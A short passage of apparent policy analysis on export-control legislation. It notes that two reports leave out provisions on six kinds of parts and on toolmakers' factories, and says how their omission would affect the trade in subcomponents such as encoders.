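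Neither report describes what happened to the six kinds of part or to the rule on toolmakers' factories. The law's effect on the trade in subcomponents would depend on those two provisions. If negotiators kept only the controls on machines, Congress would in effect have chosen the American Enterprise Institute's order, and a Japanese company could keep selling encoders to a Chinese scanner maker.
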